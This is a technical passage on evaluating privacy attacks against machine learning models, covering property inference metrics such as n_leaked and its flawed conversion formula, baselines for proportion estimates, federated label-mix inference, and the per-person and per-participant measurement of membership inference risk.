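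$$n_{\text{leaked}} = \frac{\log\big(4\omega(1-\omega)\big)}{\log\left(\max\left\{\dfrac{\min(\alpha_0,\alpha_1)}{\max(\alpha_0,\alpha_1)},\ \dfrac{1-\max(\alpha_0,\alpha_1)}{1-\min(\alpha_0,\alpha_1)}\right\}\right)}.$$

For an attack that estimates the proportion $\alpha$ itself, with an average squared error of $e$, the formula is

$$n_{\text{leaked}} = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{e}.$$

Suri and Evans trained 1,000 target models for each version of each dataset and reported the best of three attacks:

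| Data and task of the model | Property | Smallest gap with 75% accuracy | $n_{\text{leaked}}$, two proportions (median) | $n_{\text{leaked}}$, estimated proportion (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, income | Share of women | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8.8 |
| Census, income | Share of white people | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| Celebrity photos, smiling | Share of women | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10.6 |
| Celebrity photos, gender | Share of young people | 0.6 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
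| Hand X-rays, age | Share of women | 0.2 | 6.2 | 269.4 |
| Citations between papers, subject | Average number of links | – | 30.6 | – |

The formula for the citation data is different because the property is an average rather than a share. Suri and Evans conclude that most attacks reveal less than two records would, except those on the X-ray and citation data.

That conclusion depends on the formula for two proportions, which is easy to check. The check below does not come from Suri and Evans. If the attacker sees $n$ records directly, only the number with the property matters, and this number follows a binomial distribution. The best possible test picks whichever proportion makes the observed number more likely. Its accuracy is

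$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\left|\binom{n}{k}\alpha_0^k(1-\alpha_0)^{n-k}-\binom{n}{k}\alpha_1^k(1-\alpha_1)^{n-k}\right|.$$

With a single record, the attacker's best possible accuracy is $(1+|\alpha_0-\alpha_1|)/2$. For example, if the two candidate proportions are 0.5 and 1.0, a record that lacks the property shows that the proportion is 0.5, and otherwise 1.0 is the better guess. The attacker is right 75% of the time, so an accuracy of 75% corresponds to exactly one record, but the formula for converting accuracy into a number of records gives 0.4.

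| Proportions | Accuracy | Records by the formula | Records the best test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.0 | 75% | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 1.0 | 95% | 2.4 | 4 |
| 0.5 and 0.2 | 89.8% | 2.1 | 16 |
| 0.5 and 0.52 | 95% | 42 | About 6,800 |
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 95% | 84 | About 27,000 |

Suri and Evans give the example of distinguishing a dataset that is 50% women from one that is 52% women, and their answer is 42 records. But the best test on 42 records would be right only about 55% of the time. A sample of that size would contain on average 0.84 more women under the larger proportion, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 3.2.

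The source of the discrepancy is in the proof, which has three steps:

1. The best accuracy on $n$ records is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\delta$, where $\delta$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. This step is exact.
2. A standard inequality gives $\delta \le \sqrt{1-e^{-nK}}$, where $K$ is the average evidence per record, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. The proof replaces $K$, an average, with the largest evidence that a single record could provide in that direction.

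The third step loses the most. With proportions of 0.5 and 0.52, a woman's record is slight evidence for 0.52 and a man's is slight evidence for 0.5, and over many records they almost cancel out. The average evidence is

$$K = 0.52\ln\frac{0.52}{0.5}+0.48\ln\frac{0.48}{0.5}\approx 0.0008,$$

but the proof uses $\ln(0.52/0.5)\approx 0.039$, which is 49 times as large. With the correct average, the formula would give about 2,100 records instead of 42. The inequality in the second step accounts for the rest of the difference from 6,800.

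The theorem behind the formula is still correct. It limits how accurate an attacker with $n$ records could be, so $n_{\text{leaked}}$ is a lower bound on the number of records needed to reach a given accuracy. Treating this bound as the actual number is a mistake, and it undermines the measure's purpose of comparing results for different pairs of proportions. When the gap between the proportions halves, the formula's answer doubles but the true number quadruples. For a fixed pair, a more accurate attack still gets a higher $n_{\text{leaked}}$, so rankings are unaffected.

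The error makes attacks look weaker than they are. Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, interpret $n_{\text{leaked}}$ as the minimum number of records needed for equally accurate predictions. They say that most earlier attacks leaked no more information than one or two records would, and that this seems unlikely to be a serious risk in most cases. Their own attack trains a group of models on each version of the data and checks which group's predictions are more like the target model's. In distinguishing newer census data with 50% women from data with 20%, it was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 78.6% for the best earlier attack. They convert these accuracies to 2.1 and 0.8 records, but the best test would need 16 and seven records to reach them.

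Evaluators can avoid the problem by computing the exact accuracy for increasing $n$ until it reaches the attack's. For two close proportions near $\alpha$, a good approximation is

$$n \approx \frac{4\alpha(1-\alpha)\,z^2}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2},$$

where $z$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $\omega$ (1.645 for 95%). The smallest gap with 75% accuracy is also easy to interpret. One record gives 75% accuracy at a gap of 0.5, so at that gap the attacks on the share of women in the census and celebrity data were worth about one record. The attack on the X-rays managed 75% at a gap of 0.2, which would take about 11 records.

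### Estimating a proportion

A real attacker rarely knows that the proportion must be one of two numbers, so estimating it is usually more realistic. Suri and Evans's second formula is for this case and does not have the flaw of the first. The share of women in a random sample of $n$ records has variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/n$, so setting this equal to the attack's squared error gives the size of an equally accurate sample. For a dataset that is half women, an attack with a typical error of five percentage points has a squared error of 0.0025, which makes it as accurate as a random sample of 100 records.

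The main danger here is comparing an attack with too weak a baseline. Always guessing 0.5 requires no information from the model but will sometimes be close to the true proportion. Suri and Evans note that this guess has an expected squared error of 0.1 over the proportions they tested, and that their attack on race in the census data did little better. The next table shows the same comparison for all five properties. The X-ray experiment used only proportions from 0.2 to 0.8, so the constant guess has a smaller error there.

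| Property | Attack's squared error | Always guessing 0.5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, women | 0.053 | 0.10 | 47% |
| Census, white people | 0.091 | 0.10 | 9% |
| Celebrity photos, women | 0.030 | 0.10 | 70% |
| Celebrity photos, young people | 0.047 | 0.10 | 53% |
| X-rays, women | 0.001 | 0.04 | Over 95% |

Averaging $n_{\text{leaked}}$ over many proportions hides these differences. If the true share is 0.6, a constant guess of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.01 and an $n_{\text{leaked}}$ of 24. If the true share is 0.5, its $n_{\text{leaked}}$ is infinite. Over the other shares from 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, the guess averages 7.9, which is higher than the attack's published 6.0 for race in the census data and 5.1 for age in the celebrity photos. It is safer to compare the attack's squared error with that of a constant guess.

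*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) builds the comparison into its score, using the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average distance between the estimate and the truth:

$$\Delta_{\text{MAE}} = \text{MAE}_{\text{baseline}}-\text{MAE}_{\text{attack}}.$$

Zero means the attack was no better than the baseline. Absolute error is easier to read than squared error because it is in percentage points, but squared error penalizes large misses more heavily.

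The baseline should reflect what the attacker already knows. Bai (2026), in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning*, tests attacks on vertical federated learning, in which parties that hold different facts about the same people, such as a shop and a bank with common customers, train a model together. On one census dataset, where 66.2% of people were men, the attack estimated that share with an average error of 1.9 percentage points. Classifying each person and counting the results was off by 16.2 points, no better than always answering 50%, so the attack improved on both by about 14 points. But an attacker who already believed from similar public data that the share was 65% would have been off by only 1.2 points without any attack. To test whether the attack learns more than the attacker already knew, an evaluator can vary the true share and check that the estimates change with it.

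Bai's results also show why protecting individual attributes isn't enough to protect a proportion. The attack compares the overall distribution of the numbers the parties exchange, so it can use differences too small to classify one person reliably. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* makes the same point, that noise in the evidence can average out over a large batch.

### A client's mix of labels

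Some attacks estimate several proportions at once. In *Fed-Listing*, Nakarmi, Son and colleagues (2026) study a server that tries to infer the share of a client's data in each class, such as tumour-positive and normal scans in a hospital. The server first simulates federated training on its own similar data, with many mixes of classes. It records the updates to the model's last layer and trains a neural network to estimate the mix from them. It then applies this network to the real client's updates. The experiments used ten clients, 50 rounds and four datasets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other.

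Nakarmi and colleagues report three measures. Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute errors over all classes. If the true shares are 60%, 30% and 10% and the estimates are 50%, 30% and 20%, the distance is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. Half the distance is the share of data assigned to the wrong class, here 10%. Jensen–Shannon divergence also measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. Cosine similarity compares the direction of the two lists of shares and is 1 when they match.

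Cosine similarity can make an estimate look better than it is. On Cora, a set of 2,708 papers in seven subjects, the attack's estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.973 when the client's classes were equally common. But the Manhattan distance was 0.221, so the attack assigned 11% of the data to the wrong class.

The paper's baselines include random guessing but not a constant guess that all classes are equally common. The last column adds this guess for two of the settings. If a client holds only one of $T$ classes, the guess has a distance of $2(1-1/T)$.

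| Dataset and number of classes | Client's true mix | Attack's distance | Random guess | Guess of equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 7 | Equal | 0.221 | 0.399 | 0 |
| PubMed, 3 | Equal | 0.166 | 0.315 | 0 |
| Citeseer, 6 | Equal | 0.152 | 0.334 | 0 |
| Amazon Computers, 10 | Equal | 0.435 | 0.489 | 0 |
| Cora, 7 | One class only | 1.287 | 1.787 | 1.714 |
| PubMed, 3 | One class only | 1.196 | 0.940 | 1.333 |
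| Citeseer, 6 | One class only | 1.676 | 1.615 | 1.667 |
| Amazon Computers, 10 | One class only | 0.860 | 1.732 | 1.800 |

Guessing equal shares is exactly right when the classes are equal, so the attack's performance there, which Nakarmi and colleagues describe as almost perfect, is weak evidence that it has learned anything. Clients with only one class are a better test. For these clients, the attack cut the distance from the true shares by more than half on Amazon Computers, compared with guessing equal shares. It also beat that guess on Cora and PubMed, but not on Citeseer. Even at its best in this setting, the attack assigned 43% of the client's data to the wrong classes.

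The updates contain much more information than this attack extracted. Nakarmi and colleagues also tested EC-LDA, an attack in which the server alters the models it sends to clients. The distance for EC-LDA was below 0.1 in every setting. A weak result from a passive attack therefore doesn't show that a client's mix of classes is safe from a server that alters the models.

### How much does property inference matter?

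*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* argues that property inference is a minor privacy risk, using examples from earlier attacks. These attacks inferred that a classifier was trained on noisy images, or that an image generator was trained mainly on pictures of white men. Such findings might embarrass the model's owner, but they reveal very little about anyone in the data.

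The strength of this argument depends on how much a proportion reveals about one person. Suppose an attacker assumes that 10% of a clinic's patients have diabetes and then learns that the true figure is 30%. If it knows nothing else about a patient, its estimate of the chance that the patient has diabetes rises from 10% to 30%, which is a real change but far from a diagnosis. The paper's exception for clients with only one or a few people's data covers cases such as a phone that stores its owner's health measurements.

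The argument also applies better to proportions than to presence. "Bob's data include photos of Alice" is formally a property of a dataset, but it is a fact about two people however many photos Bob has. Melis and colleagues, whose face experiments are of this kind, point out that detecting a person can breach privacy even when the attacker can't tell whose photos the person appears in, because who appears with whom may reveal a close relationship.

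A different objection is that some datasets contain secrets that belong to an organisation. In *Property Inference from Poisoning*, Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar give the example of a company that shares a spam filter trained on its internal emails. If the filter reveals that the emails turned negative near the end of a financial quarter, outsiders may conclude that business is going badly. Zhang and colleagues describe two retailers that train a recommendation model together, which lets one learn which type of product sells best for the other. They say explicitly that the harm in such cases falls on the owner of the data, not the individuals in it. So property inference could be a minor threat to personal privacy and still give a company a good reason not to take part.

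Collaborative learning makes both kinds of harm more likely than releasing a single model. On phones, a client is usually one person. Among companies, the other participants may be competitors, and they may be able to influence the training. Chase and colleagues study an attacker who adds misleading records to the joint data to make a chosen property easier to infer. When the attacker supplied about 10% of the data, it could tell pairs of proportions apart with over 90% accuracy. The pairs tested included 5% and 10%. By the binomial calculation above, 90% accuracy on that pair is equivalent to seeing roughly 180 records directly.

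## Average scores and the risk to individual people

A membership attack with a true positive rate of 4% might have a 4% chance of finding any given member. It might instead find the same 4% of members every time. The average is the same, but in the second case those members have practically no privacy. An evaluator has to train the model more than once to tell the two cases apart.

### Over people, or over training runs

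Suppose the same five people are members in each of five training runs, which differ in their other records and in their random seeds. Two invented attacks each flag one of the five people per run:

| Training run | Attack D flags | Attack E flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Alice |
| 2 | Alice | Ben |
| 3 | Alice | Carla |
| 4 | Alice | David |
| 5 | Alice | Emma |

In each run, each attack finds one member in five, so the true positive rate over people is 20%. For Alice, the true positive rate over runs is 100% under attack D and 20% under attack E. For Ben, it is 0% under attack D and 20% under attack E.

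The false positive rate also has two versions. The rate across people is the share of non-members that the attack flags in one model. Alice's own rate is the share of training runs without her in which the attack still flags her. Measuring an individual rate therefore takes many training runs. By the earlier formula, showing that Alice's false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without her.

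### The most exposed images

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr measured the true positive rate of the LiRA attack both across all images and for individual images. They used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so each image was in about 10,000 training sets. With all images pooled and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of members. They then gave each image its own threshold, which allowed false positives in at most 0.1% of the models trained without that image. For the most vulnerable image, the true positive rate was 99.9%.

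Few images were this exposed. Even among the 500 most vulnerable, the pooled true positive rate was 63%. The images at the top of the ranking were mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous, or unusual (a boat on land). A model can't easily learn the label of such an image from other images, so training on the image itself changes its output a lot.

Aerni and colleagues also give an extreme example, a "name and shame" program that reveals only whether one particular person is in the data. Among 25,000 members, it exposes one, or 0.004%. Adding more people to the dataset lowers this percentage but does not protect that person.

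Few evaluators can train 20,000 models, so the paper proposes a method that needs only 64. It uses 500 "canaries", which are records designed to be about as vulnerable as the most vulnerable real ones. For ordinary image classifiers, these can be images with random wrong labels. The evaluator includes each canary in the training data of a random selection of the models, then pools the results for the canaries only. This came close to the result for the most vulnerable image. With canaries and attacks adapted to each defence, five defences leaked about ten times as much as standard evaluations had suggested. The canaries have to suit the training method, since wrong labels have no effect on a method that ignores labels. Evaluators also can't use canaries to find out which real people a model exposes.

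### Auditing each patient

In *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI* (*Nature*, June 2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues measured attack success separately for each patient. Patients often contribute several similar records, such as repeated scans, so testing single records may understate the risk to the person. The audit covered models trained on seven medical datasets. One had 21,799 electrocardiograms and another had 377,110 chest radiographs, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. The attack compares the target model's predicted probability for a patient's record with that of a model not trained on the record.

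The attack was almost always right for some patients, even where the aggregate result was close to guessing. This can happen because a few fully exposed people barely raise an average, as attack B showed earlier. The number of highly exposed patients grew substantially with model capacity. The attack also succeeded disproportionately often on under-represented groups, which Knolle and colleagues defined by disease status, self-reported race, insurance, sex or imaging protocol.

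*Study reveals privacy risks in medical AI* (2026), from the lead researchers' university, TUM, describes attackers linking some patients to the models with nearly 100% certainty. But the certainty of a "yes" also depends on the base rate, even for a patient on whom the attack nearly always succeeds.

Such an audit also needs enough runs per patient to rule out luck. With 10,000 patients and ten runs each, an attack that guesses at random would be right all ten times for about ten patients. The evaluator can avoid mistaking these lucky guesses for real exposure by identifying the patients who seem most exposed in one set of runs and measuring their risk in another.

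### One threshold, many false positive rates

Most evaluators have too few models to measure rates for each person, so they pool the scores of many people and set one threshold. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, prove that the pooled rates at a threshold $\tau$ are averages of the individual rates:

$$\mathrm{FPR}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{FPR}_x(\tau)],\qquad \mathrm{TPR}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{TPR}_x(\tau)].$$

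A pooled false positive rate of 0.1% is an average across people, so the rate could be 1% for one person and almost zero for another.

For example, suppose that membership shifts the model's confidence by three standard deviations for 10% of people and by half a standard deviation for everyone else. The attacker computes each person's likelihood ratio, as LiRA does, and applies one threshold with a pooled false positive rate of 0.1%:

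| | Strongly affected 10% | Other 90% | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR with one threshold | 1% | Almost 0 | 0.1% |
| TPR with one threshold | 75% | Almost 0 | 7.5% |
| TPR with everyone's own FPR set to 0.1% | 46% | 0.5% | 5.1% |

The likelihood ratio is almost never extreme for the weakly affected people, so nearly all false positives are in the strongly affected group, whose false positive rate is ten times the reported figure.

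An attacker looking for members among many people would still want the single threshold because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, it finds the most members for a given total number of false positives. But the attack's average is not 7.5% when each person's false positive rate is 0.1%. Jälkö and colleagues warn that this difference can distort comparisons between training methods or defences.

They correct it by rescaling each person's scores before pooling. If $s$ is the model's score for person $x$, the new score is

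$$z=\mathrm{sign}(\mu_{\text{in},x}-\mu_{\text{out},x})\,\frac{s-\mu_{\text{out},x}}{\sigma_{\text{out},x}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{in},x}$ and $\mu_{\text{out},x}$ are the person's mean scores in models trained with and without their record, and $\sigma_{\text{out},x}$ is the standard deviation without it. Everyone's non-member scores then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are normally distributed, a threshold of 3.09 gives each person a false positive rate of 0.1%. The offline version of LiRA already has this property, because it measures how unusual a score would be for a non-member.

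Jälkö and colleagues tested the correction on models for census records and CIFAR-10 images, at a false positive rate of 1%. As a reference, they averaged individual true positive rates from 4,096 models. Pooling the ordinary LiRA scores overestimated this average in every setting, while the rescaled scores came close to it with as few as 64 models. The correction requires no extra training, but it only improves the estimate of the average and doesn't show how exposed the worst-affected person is.

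### Shadow models from one pool

There is another problem with how evaluators create shadow models. Ideally, each shadow model would train on a fresh sample from the population. In practice, evaluators usually draw every training set of $N$ records from the same pool of $N_+$ records. If each set uses half the pool, any two sets share half of their records on average. The models are then more alike than models trained on independent samples, and their scores vary less. Sampling theory gives the approximate reduction. The variance that comes from the choice of data shrinks by the factor

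$$f=1-\frac{N}{N_+}.$$

Smaller variances make members and non-members look easier to separate. If both kinds of score are normally distributed, the AUC for one person depends on the gap between the two means and on $v$, the sum of the two variances:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{v}}\right),\qquad v=\sigma_{\text{out}}^2+\sigma_{\text{in}}^2.$$

Using half the pool halves both variances, which multiplies the fraction inside $\Phi$ by $\sqrt{2}$. If the correct fraction is 0.5, the true AUC is $\Phi(0.5)=0.69$, but the evaluator measures $\Phi(0.707)=0.76$. The distortion is proportionally larger at low false positive rates. In the same example with equal variances, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% rises from 0.9% to 1.8%.

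The simple correction of Jälkö and colleagues divides the observed variances by $f$. For an ROC curve, the evaluator must also multiply each test score's distance from its class mean by $1/\sqrt{f}$. This step uses the true membership labels, which is acceptable because the step corrects the evaluation and isn't part of the attack.

The simple correction can go too far. Some variation comes from random seeds, and the size of the pool doesn't affect it. A second correction therefore separates the two sources:

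$$\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2=f\,\sigma_{\text{pop}}^2+\sigma_{\text{rem}}^2,$$

where $\sigma_{\text{pop}}^2$ comes from the choice of data and $\sigma_{\text{rem}}^2$ from everything else. The evaluator measures the variance with at least two values of $f$ and fits a straight line.

Suppose the true variances are 0.6 and 0.4, for a total of 1. With half the pool, the evaluator observes 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which the simple correction raises to 1.4. With a fifth of the pool, the evaluator observes 0.48 + 0.4 = 0.88. The second correction fits a line through these two observations and recovers 0.6 and 0.4. For a person whose true AUC is 0.69, the estimate would be 0.72 without correction, 0.66 with the simple correction, and 0.69 with the second.

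Jälkö and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments that kept the training sets the same size and varied the size of the pool, with 100 target records per dataset. The uncorrected average AUC was too high, and the error grew as the training sets took up more of the pool. Both corrections worked well on images of tissue. On census records, the simple correction gave estimates that were too low when the training sets took up a large part of the pool, and the second correction was generally closer. Because the second correction requires more models, Jälkö and colleagues recommend using at least the simple one in every evaluation with shadow models.

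### When the attacker knows the other records

The full variance is right for an attacker who knows only the population the training data came from. An attacker who knows many of the training records is less uncertain about how the model would behave without the target. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* defines separate games for these cases. One fixes the record and redraws the dataset each time, and another fixes both, leaving only the randomness of training.

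Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, argue that a developer about to release a model should measure each record's risk using a fixed dataset, because a record may be an outlier in one dataset and ordinary in another. They trained a synthetic data generator repeatedly on the same 1,000 census records, changing only the random initialisation and whether the target record or a substitute was present. They called a record high-risk if its AUC in this test was above 0.8. A test that redrew the dataset for each run missed 94% of these records. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it missed 40% of the high-risk records.

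The errors behind the 94% figure are smaller than it suggests. The two AUCs typically differed by about 0.07, which is enough to move many records across a cut-off at 0.8. But knowing the rest of the data can help an attacker a lot. In tests on a fixed dataset, an attack that used this knowledge raised the average AUC from 0.601 to 0.792.

In collaborative learning, every participant knows its own part of the joint data, which is half when there are two equal parties. If all the participants except one collude, they know all the joint data except the target's. An evaluator can reproduce this by keeping the attacker's records fixed across training runs and redrawing only the others. Correcting the variance as if the attacker knew none of the records would understate the risk.

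### An AUC for each person

Measuring a person's true positive rate at a low false positive rate takes thousands of runs, so Jälkö and colleagues suggest considering an AUC for each person, as Knolle and colleagues proposed. The formula for this AUC requires only two means and two variances. With 100 runs that include Alice and 100 that don't, one false positive is a rate of 1%, so a direct count can't measure detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The same runs would estimate an AUC of 0.69 with a typical error of about 0.04. That is precise enough to separate people at very high risk from people at almost none, but not to rank people with similar risks.

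An individual AUC can miss rare leaks. If an attack fully exposes Alice in 5% of the runs that include her and reveals nothing about her in the rest, its AUC for her is 0.525, the same as attack B's AUC for a whole dataset.

The formula also assumes that membership mainly moves the average score. Suppose Alice's scores have the same mean with and without her record, but a standard deviation of 1 with it and 3 without it. The formula gives exactly 0.5. An attacker who uses the likelihood ratio would answer "member" when the score is close to the mean and achieve an AUC of 0.80. Jälkö and colleagues give a longer formula for this case.

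### The spread across participants

An average over participants can be as misleading as an average over people, unless the participants are very similar. *Res-MIA* divided CIFAR-10 evenly among ten clients and found AUCs between 0.86 and 0.89 for individual clients, compared with 0.88 overall. If each client's AUC was calculated from the 100 of its records in the main test, chance alone could explain the differences. The average describes every client well here, which was likely given the even split.

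In *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning*, Jung, Biswas and Palamidessi (2025) studied 200 participants with two kinds of handwritten-digit data. Their training method keeps several models, and each participant joins the one that fits its data best. When 10% of participants had the less common kind of data, the membership inference attack's balanced accuracy was 81% for this minority and 51.5% for the majority. The average weighted by number of participants is 54%, which looks almost harmless. The minority figure fell to 63% when the minority made up 30% of participants, and both groups were at about 52% when they were equal in size. The minority's model had few training records, which probably explains its vulnerability. The gap might be smaller if everyone shared one model.

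In *FinP*, Zhao, Srewa and Elmalaki (2025) measured how much attack success varied between clients. They treated 30 people with motion-sensor data as 30 clients and tested whether a server could tell which client a training record came from. Random guessing would be right 3.3% of the time. They reported the largest gap between two clients and the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across clients divided by the mean.

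| Training | Average attack accuracy | Coefficient of variation | Largest gap between clients | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.3% | 0.94 | 48 points | 77.0% |
| Differentially private, $\varepsilon = 32$ | 16.6% | 1.15 | 50 points | 42.3% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that differential privacy made the risk less equal. But multiplying the average by the coefficient of variation gives a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points without differential privacy and 19 with it. The coefficient rose mostly because the average fell, so an evaluator should also report the standard deviation in percentage points.

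The average true positive rate also depends on whether an evaluator averages over records or over participants. Suppose nine hospitals train on 10,000 records each and a small clinic trains on 200. At the same false positive rate, an attack finds 1% of each hospital's records and 60% of the clinic's. The average true positive rate is 1.1% over records and 6.9% over participants. The clinic could not tell from either average that the attack finds most of its patients' records.

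False positives can also cluster at one participant. If the clinic supplies 2% of the non-members in the test and all the false positives come from it, a pooled false positive rate of 1% means a rate of 50% at the clinic. The evaluator should report the true and false positive rates for each participant, using non-members from that participant's own source, as described earlier.

Risk estimates have wider margins of error for participants with fewer records. If an attack finds 120 of the clinic's 200 records, the 95% confidence interval for the share found is about 53% to 67%, assuming the records are independent. If it finds 12 of 20, the interval is 36% to 81%. When many participants are compared, the one with the highest measured risk may rank first partly by chance, so the evaluator should measure its risk again in new training runs.
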